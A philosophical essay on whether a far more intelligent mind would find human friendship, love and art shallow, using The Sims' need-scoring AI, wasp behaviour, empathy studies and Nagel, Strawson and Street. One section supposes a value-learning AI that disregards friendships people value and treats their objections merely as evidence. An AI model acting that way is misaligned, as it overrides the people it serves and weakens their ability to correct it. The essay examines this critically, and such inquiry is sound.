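# Does Greater Intelligence Change Which Values Look Worthwhile? The Argument from Viewing Human Life as a Simulation Game

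## What is the simulation-game argument?

The Sims is a computer game about ordinary domestic life, designed by Will Wright and released by the studio Maxis in February 2000. Players design both the houses and the people who live in them. OPB's *'The Sims,' gaming's ultimate social sandbox, turns 25* (2025) describes whole families of characters with their own identities, jobs and relationships. A player looking down into one of these houses sees little people cook, paint, flirt, quarrel and marry. The player also sees meters for needs such as hunger, bladder and fun, and soon learns that these meters account for most of what the little people do when left alone.

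The simulation-game argument is roughly that a mind far more intelligent than ours would see human love, art and friendship the way a player of The Sims sees the characters' friendships, and that this should lower our own opinion of them. The argument matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers propose that an AI should serve our values as smarter and better-informed versions of us would describe them. If those versions of us would find friendship trivial, an AI built that way might disregard it.

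### How a Sim decides what to do

*Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (Forbus and Wright, 2001), a guide for people who wanted to add objects to the game, gives the most direct account of how Sims choose what to do. Everything in the simulated house is an object with a list of actions a Sim can perform with it. Each action has a procedure for carrying it out, a check on whether it is currently possible, and a set of numbers called advertisements. These show how much the action would satisfy each of the Sim's needs: energy, comfort, hunger, hygiene, bladder, room (the state of the surroundings), social, fun and mood. A toilet advertises up to 70 points of bladder. Feeding the fish in an aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 points of fun, depending on how playful the Sim is. Unless the player steps in, the Sim goes through every available action of every object and takes the one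 that maximises its current happiness.

The information that food relieves hunger is therefore stored in the refrigerator, not in the Sim. The refrigerator also contains the instructions for using it, which the Sim runs. Other Sims work the same way. Forbus and Wright call Sims "just a somewhat more elaborate object" and give the example of a kiss. SimSam picks the kiss from the actions that SimMary has on offer. The program then creates an invisible "social interaction" object, SimSam's process passes into it (as does SimMary's, if she isn't busy), and the kiss runs from there.

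Mark Brown's video essay *The Genius AI Behind The Sims* explains how the game weighs a Sim's needs. Each need runs from −100 to +100 and keeps falling, at rates that Maxis tuned to produce about three meals a day and eight hours of sleep. The game multiplies each advertised gain by a weight that reflects the Sim's current state, so a bed attracts an exhausted Sim much more than a rested one. It then adjusts for personality and distance. The weights change in different ways for different needs. The weight on hunger is almost nothing for a full Sim and enormous for a starving one, whereas the weights on fun, company and comfort rise as the Sim gets happier. Maxis took that idea from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people turn to social and intellectual pursuits once they have met their basic needs.

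An example with invented numbers shows how the procedure works for a Sim named Ana. It replaces the game's various curves with a single straight-line weight, (100 − current level) ÷ 100, which is 0 for a need at +100 and 2 for a need at −100.

| Action | Need | Current level | Weight | Advertised gain | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eat from the fridge | Hunger | −40 | 1.4 | 30 | 42 |
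| Chat with Ben | Social | −60 | 1.6 | 25 | 40 |
| Paint at the easel | Fun | 30 | 0.7 | 20 | 14 |
| Go to bed | Energy | 60 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |

Ana eats. Her hunger level rises to −10, the weight on it drops to 1.1, and a second helping now scores only 33. Chatting with Ben still scores 40, so she goes over to him. If Ben had been at the far end of the garden, and the distance had halved that score to 20, Ana would have had the second helping instead, even though Ben and her history with him would have been the same.

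The released game makes this choice partly random. PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good* quotes Wright as saying that in early versions "the autonomy was too good", so almost anything the player did was worse than leaving the Sims on autopilot. Maxis therefore had each Sim choose at random from its top few options, and with scores of 42 and 40, Ana might well have gone to Ben first.

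Friendship is also a score. The Sims Wiki, a collaboratively written reference site, gives the thresholds for the first game. A relationship was originally one number from −100 to +100, until an expansion pack split it into a daily score and a slower-moving lifetime score. Two Sims are friends as long as each has a daily score of at least 50 towards the other. At a daily score of 70, a successful romantic interaction produces a crush, or love if the lifetime score has also reached 70. The daily score drops by two points a day between Sims who live in different households. Suppose a chat raises Ana's and Ben's daily scores towards each other from 46 to 51, making them friends. If they live in different households and don't get in touch, both scores fall to 49 by the next day and the friendship ends.

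Marriage depends on the same score. In *The Sims*, a radio report by Pesca (2002), a player explains that when the score is high enough, the option to propose comes up in a menu "and then wedding just happens". Brown describes how The Sims 3 also goes through the background characters, whom the player isn't watching, each day and scores the big changes that could happen to them, such as getting a job or falling in love.

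Art looks no more worthwhile in the game. Another player told Pesca that Sims care about an object's price but not its appearance. Short (2009) wrote a comic diary from a Sim's point of view in *Sims 3 in review*. The Sim makes a "blobby painting", wakes up every day astonished to be hungry, and one morning stops wishing to be a famous film composer and finds chess fascinating.

Forbus and Wright also built a "Joy Booth", a converted shower that advertises large gains in social, fun and mood. Sims rated the booth and their friends on the same scale, and the booth scored higher. They used it so much that they socialised much less, which weakened their relationships, and they lost sleep to keep using it. In early versions they carried on until they collapsed.

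### The argument, premise by premise

Someone who knows how the scores work will find it easy to think that a Sim's friendship doesn't amount to much. The argument goes from that reaction to a conclusion about us:

1. We judge a Sim's friendship to be shallow.
2. We judge it so because we are so much more intelligent than a Sim.
3. A mind far more intelligent than ours would stand to us as we stand to Sims.
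4. So that mind would judge our love, art and friendship to be shallow.
5. Its judgement, or the judgement of our own enhanced selves, is authoritative about what these things are worth.
6. So our love, art and friendship are worth less than we think.

Intelligence here means the ability to model the world, predict it and find ways to reach goals in it. It does not include kindness, taste or good judgement about what to care about, which a very intelligent mind might or might not have.

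The first four steps only predict the observer's opinion of friendship. The argument needs premise 5 to conclude anything about what friendship is worth, so a person can accept the prediction and still value friends as before, because they don't think the observer's opinion settles the matter. A person can also reject the argument by agreeing that a wiser judge's opinion would settle it but doubting that a wiser judge would be so dismissive.

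Premise 2 is crucial because the argument can be extended from Sims to us only if the gap in intelligence causes our low opinion of Sims. If we instead have a low opinion of them because, for instance, they have no inner life and so can't enjoy their friendships, a smarter observer would not find the same thing missing in us, however large the gap in intelligence.

Even premise 1 is open to doubt. *Making Right(s) Decision* (Kim, 2005) collected posts from players' forums. Some players described with relish how they drowned their Sims or shut them in rooms with no toilet. Others, particularly after The Sims 2 gave the characters memories and old age, couldn't bring themselves to do it, and one refused to kill Sims that represented family members and close friends. Affection for a Sim isn't the same as a high opinion of its friendships. Still, both groups of players were far more intelligent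 than their Sims, and their attitudes toward them differed.

The developers tried to encourage the warmer attitude. Brown recounts that Wright was surprised in playtests by how readily people made up elaborate stories about their Sim families. *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, on a talk by a different Brown who was a developer on The Sims 2, give the aim as "how to seem intelligent, not how to be intelligent". This suggests that players think little of a Sim's friendship at least partly because they find out how it works. A player who never thinks about the scores may see two people getting on well.

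The word "shallow" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a thing is simple enough to predict from a few numbers, or that it has little worth. Ana's friendship with Ben is obviously shallow in the first sense, but the conclusion needs the second. The argument would still have to show that being simple in this way makes a friendship less worthwhile.

Researchers have published claims similar to Premise 3. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, in a paper on whether superintelligent machines would choose to play games with us, assume that the gap between such a machine and us would resemble the one between grown-ups and children, between experts and beginners, or between people and animals. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, says that a superintelligence's intellectual capacities would exceed ours as ours exceed those of ants. These comparisons suggest different attitudes toward us. An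 adult can find a child's friendships simple and still be very glad that the child has them. An expert usually cares about the same things as the novice and is better at them. Only the comparison with ants naturally suggests indifference, and none of the comparisons quite matches the relation between a player and a Sim.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives an example of what a smarter mind would see in us. It describes friendship as "a distant echo of our need for allies in a tribal setting". This is about as close as one can get to reading a human being's social meter, as a player would read a game character's. The essay, however, uses the description to argue that our ideals depend on the particular history of our species, and that an AI without that history would have to learn about them from scratch.

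The whole argument does not come from any one philosopher. *Die Sims* (Savina, 2020), an essay on the game as a digital dollhouse, comes close to its starting point. Savina writes that Sims "show us our own life in its repetitive banality", and that a player may wonder afterwards whether a career and a well-run household are really the highest goals. Wright has made similar remarks, and Kim quotes his description of Sims as "like human guinea pigs" who make players realise how much of their own life is a strategy game.

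Neither bases the point on intelligence, and Savina stresses the differences between Sims and people as much as the similarities. Sims have no inner conflicts, and nothing really new can happen in their world. When players on YouTube tried to live for a day exactly as their Sims had, many went hungry, because a Sim might eat only one yogurt or two slices of chocolate cake in a day. Sims left to themselves could also spend 40 minutes drinking a glass of water at the bathroom mirror.

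The simulation-game argument is separate from the idea that we live in a computer simulation. That idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though Gleiser uses the same game to explain it in *Why Reality Is Not a Video Game*.

### What sort of value is at stake

Philosophers distinguish final values, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental values, which people want because they lead to something else. Petersen gives the example of someone who wants money for a vacation, wants the vacation to relax, and wants to relax to feel good. They have little to say about why they want to feel good, so the chain of reasons ends there. The queen has only instrumental value for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and will sacrifice its queen whenever that wins the game.

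Whether something has instrumental value depends on facts about its effects. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses vaccination as an example. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, its value comes from its expected effect on something more basic, avoiding the flu. A person who learned that the vaccine didn't work would lose that reason to want it. Better information often corrects instrumental values in this way, and nobody would find this example disturbing.

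The simulation-game argument is more ambitious because it is meant to apply to things that people value for their own sake. A Sim values friendship only as a means. Ana goes to Ben for points, and she'd go to the Joy Booth instead because it gives her more. A person who would swap a friend for a machine that produced the same good mood also values the friend only as a means, but many people would say they don't see their friends that way. If they're right about themselves, the smarter mind can't dismiss their friendships merely by pointing out a more efficient source of good moods.

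Premise 5 also needs an answer to an old puzzle, which Petersen traces to Aristotle and David Hume, about how anyone could correct a final value. To find fault with a goal, one has to measure it against some standard. But then the standard is what one really cares about, and the goal was a means to it. If that's right, it's unclear what standard the smarter mind would use to find friendship wanting, other than some value of its own. Petersen thinks there is a way around the puzzle, by building a complex final value that can be learned out of a blend of simpler ones.

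### Who is doing the looking

The argument comes in three versions, depending on whose judgement premise 5 has in mind, and they have different weaknesses.

In one version of the argument, an alien or a superintelligent machine looks at human life. Petersen expects that such a machine might well have no interest in social connection or high art, because its values could be quite different from ours. The same passage says it might not love doughnuts or sunny beaches either, but that indifference wouldn't mean it had discovered something wrong with them. So the observer's lack of interest, even if we could be sure of it, is poor evidence for the conclusion unless it comes from understanding something we've missed.

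Conitzer reverses the comparison and imagines ants trying to align human beings, that is, to make them act in ways that favour ants. In one imagined case, the humans never develop science. The natural lesson is that a simple creature can fail to see what a more complex one can do. There may likewise be goods that we are too limited to appreciate. That would make our lives more limited than they could be, but it would not make our friendships worthless.

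In another version, the observer is a person who looks back on their old life after cognitive enhancement (any intervention that raises mental abilities) has made them vastly more intelligent. This observer's judgment deserves more weight than the alien's because they have experienced human friendships as well as great intelligence. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that radical enhancement would change our values dramatically, a prediction close to premise 4. But he does not conclude that our present values are mistaken. According to *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, he thinks we have reason now to resist such a change, and so to avoid radical enhancement, however good our later lives might be by our later values, because we risk ceasing to care about particular things we care about today.

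The last version involves value learning, which means designing an AI to find out what people value and act on it, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Such an AI needs a definition of what it is trying to find out. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* gives the long-standing candidate as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. This is a form of idealised reflection, which settles what a person values by asking what their idealised self would want. The idealised self is a hypothetical version of that person who knows more, reasons better or has reflected longer.

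Petersen borrows an example from Bostrom that shows how an AI could work with a target like this. Bostrom imagines telling an AI to realise the values that he has described in an envelope. As the AI learns more about Bostrom, it revises its beliefs about what he is likely to have written, but its final goal never changes. If the envelope instead contained the description "whatever these people would want if they were vastly more intelligent", the AI would have to estimate, among many other things, what those people would think of friendship after an enhancement that none of them has had.

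This version doesn't require anyone to meet or become a superior being, since an estimate of a hypothetical person's opinion is enough. Nor does anyone have to be persuaded of premise 5, because the designers have already built it into the AI's goal. If premise 4 is true of idealised selves, or if the AI wrongly concludes that it is, the AI will give little weight to friendships that actual people treasure. Those people can object, but the AI will treat their objections only as evidence of what the idealised selves would want.

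## What makes a game character's friendship shallow?

According to premise 2, we think little of Ana's friendship with Ben because we are so much more intelligent than they are. But Ana differs from us in many other ways, and any of them could be the real reason. We can test this by imagining the differences changed one at a time and seeing which changes alter our opinion of the friendship.

### What Ana lacks

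| Feature | Ana | A human friend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | None, as far as anyone can tell. A low social level changes her scores but doesn't feel like loneliness. | Enjoys the friend's company and misses it. |
| Understanding of the friend | None. Ben's own object supplies the instructions for talking to him. | Knows what the friend fears, hopes for and finds funny. |
| Memory | In the original game, little more than a score. A level of 51 has the same effect whether it follows a terrible quarrel or weeks of small talk. | Remembers particular events, which change how the two treat each other. |
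| Acting against the script | Picks from her highest-scoring actions, whatever they are. | Can notice a habit, question it and sometimes drop it. |
| Complexity | Fits on a page. | Nobody has a full description. |

Suppose Ana's code stays the same but she is now conscious, so a low social level hurts and chatting with Ben is a pleasure. A player can still predict what she'll do from a few numbers, and her friendship is as simple as before. But deleting Ben would now be cruel. The friendship is now good for someone, even though Ana hasn't become more intelligent.

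We can instead add complexity without consciousness. Ana now runs on a program with billions of parameters, remembers every conversation she has had with Ben, and writes him birthday poems that no player could have predicted, but she still feels nothing. This friendship would be fascinating to study, as the weather is, but it's hard to see who would lose anything if it ended. Some philosophers would object that a program able to do all this would have to be conscious. If they're right, the case is impossible, but that doesn't help premise 2, because our reason for thinking better of the friendship would then be Ana's consciousness.

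In the third case, a scientist has a perfect model of the brain of an ordinary woman, Carla, and can predict everything she does. On Monday he writes down that on Thursday her friend will call from the hospital, and that Carla will leave work within five minutes and cry in the car park before going in. All of it happens. The friend has as much reason to be grateful as if nobody had predicted it, and she would probably have predicted most of it herself. We rely on good friends partly because we know what they will do. Maxis made Ana's choices partly random, but nobody thinks this makes her friendships deeper.

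Consciousness alone doesn't give us everything we want from a friendship. The conscious Ana would still leave Ben for the Joy Booth, or for any other Sim who advertised more points. If she had some understanding as well, she might know that Ben is afraid of the dark, be pleased when things go well for him, and sit up with him when the booth would be more fun. This looks much more like caring about a friend for his own sake. With memory, she could also care about Ben as the person who forgave her last winter. Memory seems to deepen a friendship, but a friendship can seemingly have some worth without it. A person with severe amnesia may greet an old friend with delight and recall nothing they did together. We'd call that a sad loss, but we'd still say that something of value was left.

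Understanding a friend takes intelligence, so whether a friendship is shallow depends partly on intelligence. But the intelligence that matters here is Ana's own, and she needs only enough to know Ben as a particular person. Humans already have that much, and they would not lose it if a more intelligent mind appeared.

### Changing the observer instead

Those cases varied Ana or the friendship, but we can also vary the observer. An eight-year-old who learns how the scores work can come to the same low opinion of Ana's friendship as a professor. A brilliant physicist who glances at the screen without knowing the game may not. The child and the physicist judge the friendship differently because the child knows more about how Sims work.

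Intelligence helps an observer acquire such knowledge. A skilled jeweller can see that a diamond is really glass when a customer can't. But her skill doesn't make the stone worthless, and a better jeweller wouldn't discover that all the real diamonds were glass too. Similarly, a very intelligent observer would be good at detecting whether our friendships lacked experience or understanding. If they have both, greater intelligence should lead the observer to notice that.

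### The wasp that kept checking its burrow

Observers don't always discover what is going on in a mind. The standard example of a simple mind that looks clever is Sphex, a kind of digger wasp. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the popular story, she did this forty times in a row. The story illustrates rote behaviour, in which an animal follows a fixed routine without understanding its purpose.

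The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this sort of mindless competence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used it to describe a fear people have about free will, that we might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Premise 3 is very close to this fear, with a more intelligent being in the experimenter's position.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the wasps had never behaved so uniformly. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre first reported the forty repetitions in 1879. In the same chapter, he described another colony of the same species whose wasps learned after a few trials to drag the cricket straight in. Hofstadter and Dennett took the story from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who told it almost word for word in two books of the 1960s and seems to have found it in a popular work on biology. Immediately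 after the story, that work described an American wasp that escaped from the loop, but Wooldridge left this out.

Later researchers got mixed results too. The most careful test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey to fifteen different positions for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated their check all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Walter Teschner, working in the 1950s with a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, could get no more than three or four repetitions. One of his wasps had dug her burrow on a steep slope and failed six times to grab her caterpillar quickly enough as she turned round at the entrance. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, and held it back with her legs while she turned.

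The repetition may also be less stupid than it looks. Some wasps pull their prey in backwards, so they need to go into the burrow first to turn round. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey and going back in helped keep it from getting stuck. If so, experimenters mistook a sensible precaution for a pointless ritual because they didn't know what it was for.

This history illustrates how easily observers can mistake their own ignorance for another creature's simplicity. Everyone who told the story was far more intelligent than a wasp, by about the same margin. But Brockmann, who studied the wasps for five years, was impressed by their versatility, while writers who had read one paragraph about them thought of them as little machines. This doesn't prove that a wasp understands her own behaviour, and twelve of Brockmann's wasps did go on to the end.

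Keijzer suggests another reason the story is so persuasive. He cites an experiment in which moving shapes that normally look alive stopped looking alive once viewers could start the display themselves. He hypothesizes that the wasp in the story seems like a mechanism because the experimenter has complete control over her. This fits The Sims well, since a player can pause Ana, send her to bed or remove the door of her room. Some of our low opinion of her may come from that control, and having complete control over someone doesn't require being more intelligent than they are.

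We can take only limited comfort from the wasp. Nobody is underestimating Ana, since her makers wrote her code and explained how it works. A mind that knew us as thoroughly as Maxis knows Ana wouldn't make the experimenters' mistake. Isaksen and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligence would know us that well, and suggest that our behaviour might stump it, just as far simpler organisms often stump us. But Carla's case suggests that we needn't hope they are right, because a friendship can be worthwhile even if the friends are predictable.

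### The same message from a person and from an AI

A weakness of thought experiments is that readers may not share the author's reactions. Psychologists have run similar experiments on thousands of people, keeping a supportive message the same and changing what participants believe about its source.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the basic design, people described a recent emotional experience and read a reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that another person had written it. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the others did, and they reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. When participants suspected, without prompting, that a supposedly human writer had used AI, they rated the reply lower.

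The effect isn't large. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) reports d = 0.34 for the original version of the first study, meaning the two groups' average ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random participant from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time. Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student, repeated the study as a class project with a newer AI model and 272 participants, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47.

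The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes studies in which an AI wrote replies that emphasised different parts of empathy. Replies that showed an understanding of the participant's feelings got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as AI or human. Replies that expressed shared feeling or concern did better when participants thought a human had written them. People seem willing to believe that a machine has worked out how they feel, but less willing to believe that it feels anything with them. Some participants chose to wait for a human who would only read their story and send nothing back.

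Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found mixed results in two experiments reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. They showed people relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, and labelled it as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the labels made no significant difference. That may be because many people hadn't taken them in, since the researchers had to exclude 288 others who couldn't correctly recall their instructions. In the second, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. Advice labelled as human then scored 3.91 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.60 for advice labelled as AI, and 3.41 against 3.08 on whether the author seemed to have similar emotions or experiences. The labels still had no significant effect on whether the author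 seemed to detect the reader's emotions or to be motivated to help. These participants were also judging advice to an imaginary friend, whereas the people in the 2025 studies had just described something from their own lives.

In both experiments, participants rated the AI's advice as better than the human advice, whichever label it carried. This matters for premise 2 because, when the AI label lowered a rating, it is hard to argue that participants were looking down on a less capable writer.

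In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) told participants truthfully which replies came from humans and which from AI, and let them choose between the two. Across four studies, participants chose a human reply between 57% and 62% of the time, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they received. In the study closest to ordinary life, 148 people described their own situations and chose who would write to them. They chose a human 58% of the time, although about a quarter chose the AI in most cases.

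So people care about something besides the quality of the words, and a natural candidate is whether the writer has experiences. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user distrusted a program that could not feel emotions, although another found its message kind despite knowing it was automated. But people may simply have a general aversion to algorithms, as Wenger and colleagues point out. Participants in these studies also judged only how empathic a stranger's message was or whom they would like to hear from, not what a friendship was worth. Still, the experiments make it harder to believe that we find a relationship shallow only when the other party is less intelligent than we are.

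### Children, dogs and chimpanzees

Real cases show how more intelligent minds regard simpler ones. Two four-year-olds may become best friends because they both like the same toy digger. Their parents can see exactly why and could probably predict the next quarrel, but they will still drive across town so that the children can play together, and they'll be upset if one of the families moves away. Knowing that a dog will never understand their job doesn't usually make owners think less of its attachment. Primatologists spend years recording which chimpanzees groom and defend one another, which suggests that they don't think the bonds are trivial.

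Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. Isaksen and colleagues include both dog toys and bullfighting in their catalogue of games that humans play with animals. The gap in intelligence between people and dogs is similar to the gap between people and bulls, so something else must account for most of the difference in how these games treat the two animals.

Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. When one boat held a human and the other a dog, 85% of the adults saved the human, compared with 35% of the children. Another 28% of the children saved the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. Yet children and adults gave similar answers when asked how smart humans and dogs are and how much they can feel. Children who spent time with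 dogs favoured humans less, but a smaller follow-up found no significant difference, and families that already like dogs are more likely to have one.

Within each group, though, participants who thought the animals were less intelligent compared with humans tended to favour humans more. A defender of premise 2 can build on this by arguing that adults and children, or people and dogs, may be too alike to show how a superintelligence would see us. Adults have all been children, and dogs are social mammals that show affection in ways we recognise. More generally, we eat animals and experiment on them. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, propose that people like animals when they think emotionally but give them a lower moral status than humans when they deliberate. If so, a more powerful and less emotional mind might set aside feelings like our fondness for dogs.

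The best evidence on why we discount animals comes from *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022), which reports six studies with a total of 2,217 participants. In one, 253 Americans read about research on enhancing the minds of humans and chimpanzees, then decided which of two patients should get a life-saving medicine. The researchers varied both patients' mental capacities, from the level of an animal to well above that of a normal human.

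| Patients | Chose the human | Saw them as equal | Chose the chimpanzee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human has higher capacities | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Equal capacities | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Chimpanzee has higher capacities | 53% | 18% | 29% |

If people discounted animals only because animals are less intelligent, the 70% in the middle row should have been close to zero, and most people should have chosen the cleverer chimpanzee. Capacity clearly matters, since support for the human falls from 85% to 53% as the comparison shifts in the chimpanzee's favour. But Caviola and colleagues conclude that species membership was the main reason for favouring humans. Even the effect of capacity may not be due to intelligence alone. In a companion study, their description of a patient with higher capacities included more complex relationships and feelings such as grief and guilt, which are among the things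 Ana lacks.

These results give us some reason to worry about how a superintelligence would treat us. If it favoured its own kind as we favour ours, it might neglect us however rich our lives were. That neglect would reflect a bias and would not show that our friendships are shallow. Many participants thought that members of every species should put their own species first. Someone with that view can expect an alien to save another alien before a human and still deny that human lives are shallow. Similarly, parents save their own child first without thinking that the neighbours' children have worthless friendships.

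The complaint that real gaps are too small is harder to answer, because nobody has observed a larger one between two minds known to be conscious. Ana is far below us, but she differs from us in so many other ways that comparing her with us can't settle the question. A defender who relies on this uncertainty would need to name something that a far greater mind has and we lack, whose absence would matter as much as Ana's lack of feeling.

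Richer experience is probably the best candidate. A being whose joys were a thousand times as varied as ours could reasonably think its friendships were better. It might see ours the way we see the friendship between the two four-year-olds with their digger. But unlike Ana, those children would lose something if their friendship ended.

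## Does seeing how love and art work make them less worthwhile?

A far smarter observer might have no richer experiences than ours and still understand us much better than we understand ourselves. The scientist who can predict everything Carla does could presumably also explain why she loves her friend, from her hormones and childhood back to the evolution of apes. Players who learn how the relationship scores work tend to think less of a Sim's friendship. Perhaps anyone who understood Carla's friendship equally well would think less of it too.

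Understanding something sometimes makes it less worthwhile. A conjuring trick is less fun for someone who has spotted the hidden pocket. Or suppose Tom discovers that his best friend Leo has been taking money from Tom's mother to spend time with him. Tom would be upset that Leo didn't care about him, and he'd be right to think the friendship was worth less than he had believed. If he had instead learned that they became friends because their surnames put them side by side in the school register, he would also know how the friendship came about, but he'd have no reason to be upset. A music student who learns why a chord change in a Bach fugue sounds so satisfying will usually still enjoy it. So it matters whether the full explanation of human love would show that people don't really care about each other, or only how they came to care.

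### Stepping back

In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes how ordinary people can step back and view their own lives, much as a player looks down into a house in The Sims. They take their careers, families and appearance very seriously, but they can also watch themselves with the detached amazement they'd feel watching an ant struggle up a heap of sand. Their aims then look arbitrary, and their reasons for pursuing them rest on habits and responses they never question. Yet they go on caring almost as much as before. Nagel thinks human life is absurd because people can't give up either viewpoint, so they keep taking seriously what they know they can't ultimately defend.

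He rejects some more familiar reasons for calling life absurd. If a life of seventy years is absurd, one that lasted forever would be infinitely absurd. He also denies that every reason needs a further reason. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache, goes to an exhibition by a painter they admire, or stops a child from touching a hot stove needs no further justification. The doubt arises only when they ask what supports the whole system in which these count as good reasons.

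Nagel says that a mouse's life isn't absurd, because a mouse can't see that it is only a mouse. Ana can't step back from her life either, but human beings can, and they don't need to be especially clever to do it. A teenager facing an exam can wonder whether exams, or anything else, really matter. A superintelligence would know far more about why people value things. But the teenager's doubt already covers everything, so it's hard to see how the extra knowledge would strengthen it.

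The smarter mind could also step back from its own life. Nagel points out that people who hope to find meaning by serving something larger than themselves can doubt the larger thing too. In one of his examples, we learn that other creatures have bred us for food. Our lives would then matter to the breeders, but it's unclear why that should make our lives meaningful to us. A superintelligence that thought mapping the galaxy was more important than friendship could ask why the mapping mattered, and it might have no better answer than Carla has about her friend.

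Nagel adds that if nothing matters from the detached viewpoint, that fact doesn't matter either, so we can respond to it with irony instead of despair. In *Is Life Absurd?* (1990), Westphal and Cherry reject both his claim that life is absurd and the comfort he offers. If they're right, stepping back gives the simulation-game argument even less support.

Humans soon drop the detached view and return to ordinary life, but a very different mind might keep it permanently and lose interest in friendship. That loss of interest, like a machine's indifference to doughnuts, wouldn't show that the mind had found anything wrong with friendship.

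### Joining in and managing

The contrast between living a life and looking at it from outside also applies to how we see other people. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) starts from how much we care about other people's intentions towards us. If someone steps on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. Gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and the love two adults have for each other all belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude. When we take the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, cure, train or avoid. We may still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love. But if we take a wholly objective attitude towards someone, we can't quarrel or reason with them, and can at most pretend to.

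This is a good description of how a player treats Ana. We also take the objective attitude towards normal adults for short periods, because we need a rest from being involved or are curious about how they work. A nurse whose patient insults her may think about his medication and not take it personally, though she'll be hurt if her husband says the same thing at dinner.

Strawson thinks that seeing a conflict "between our humanity and our intelligence" would distort both, though he says it is tempting. The simulation-game argument can lead people to make the same mistake, by concluding that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see people only as a player sees Sims. But the nurse doesn't become less intelligent when she goes home. She probably understands her husband much better than she understands the patient, and knows that he snaps at people when his back hurts.

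Strawson's own subject is determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything we do. He argues that believing it wouldn't give us a reason to take the objective attitude towards everyone. We take that attitude towards a person with severe delusions because they can't take part in an ordinary relationship, not because we've discovered that their behaviour has causes. Everyone else's behaviour may have causes too. So a complete explanation of why Carla's friend was kind to her wouldn't give Carla a reason to stop being grateful, unless it showed that the friend meant no kindness. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, reads the lecture as offering a picture of moral relationships that is "naturalistic without being reductionistic", meaning that they can be part of the natural world without being reducible to something simpler.

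Strawson thinks that human beings, as we are, couldn't keep up the objective attitude all the time, but an engineered superintelligence perhaps could. He also argues, however, that if we could choose whether to give up the participant attitude, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true. A mind that gave it up would lose gratitude, forgiveness and mutual love, so it would need a reason to think the exchange worthwhile, and knowing what causes these feelings would not be enough.

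### The evolutionary debunking argument

The causes of friendship are a bigger problem for people who think it is valuable regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism about value as the view that some truths about what is valuable hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we'd have after reflection. Her argument is the best-known evolutionary debunking argument, meaning one that uses the evolutionary origin of our values to cast doubt on what we believe about them. It goes roughly as follows:

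1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Either that influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, or it led our ancestors towards them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, our values match the truth only by luck, and most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it led our ancestors towards them, it must have done so because grasping these truths helped them to reproduce. But that is a poor scientific explanation of our values.
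5. So realists can't give a good account of how our values are related to the truth, and we should reject realism.

Street supports the first step by imagining our values reversed. An animal that saw danger as a reason to do something would run off cliffs and leave few descendants. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have a reason to return good treatment. These are the values we'd expect selection to favour. Chimpanzees that receive help or grooming also seem to feel drawn to return the favour.

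Street thinks we inherit basic tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, rather than finished opinions. Selection shaped these tendencies, and they influenced the judgements that people later learned to put into words. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care intensely about the community and hardly at all about our own survival. She says the details of her evolutionary claims are speculative, but that her argument depends only on the outline being right.

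She illustrates the third step with a boat. Someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat will probably end up somewhere else. As an invented example, suppose there are twenty independent yes-or-no questions about value, and selection has an even chance of pushing us towards the right answer to each. The chance that it pushes us towards at least fifteen right answers is only about 2%.

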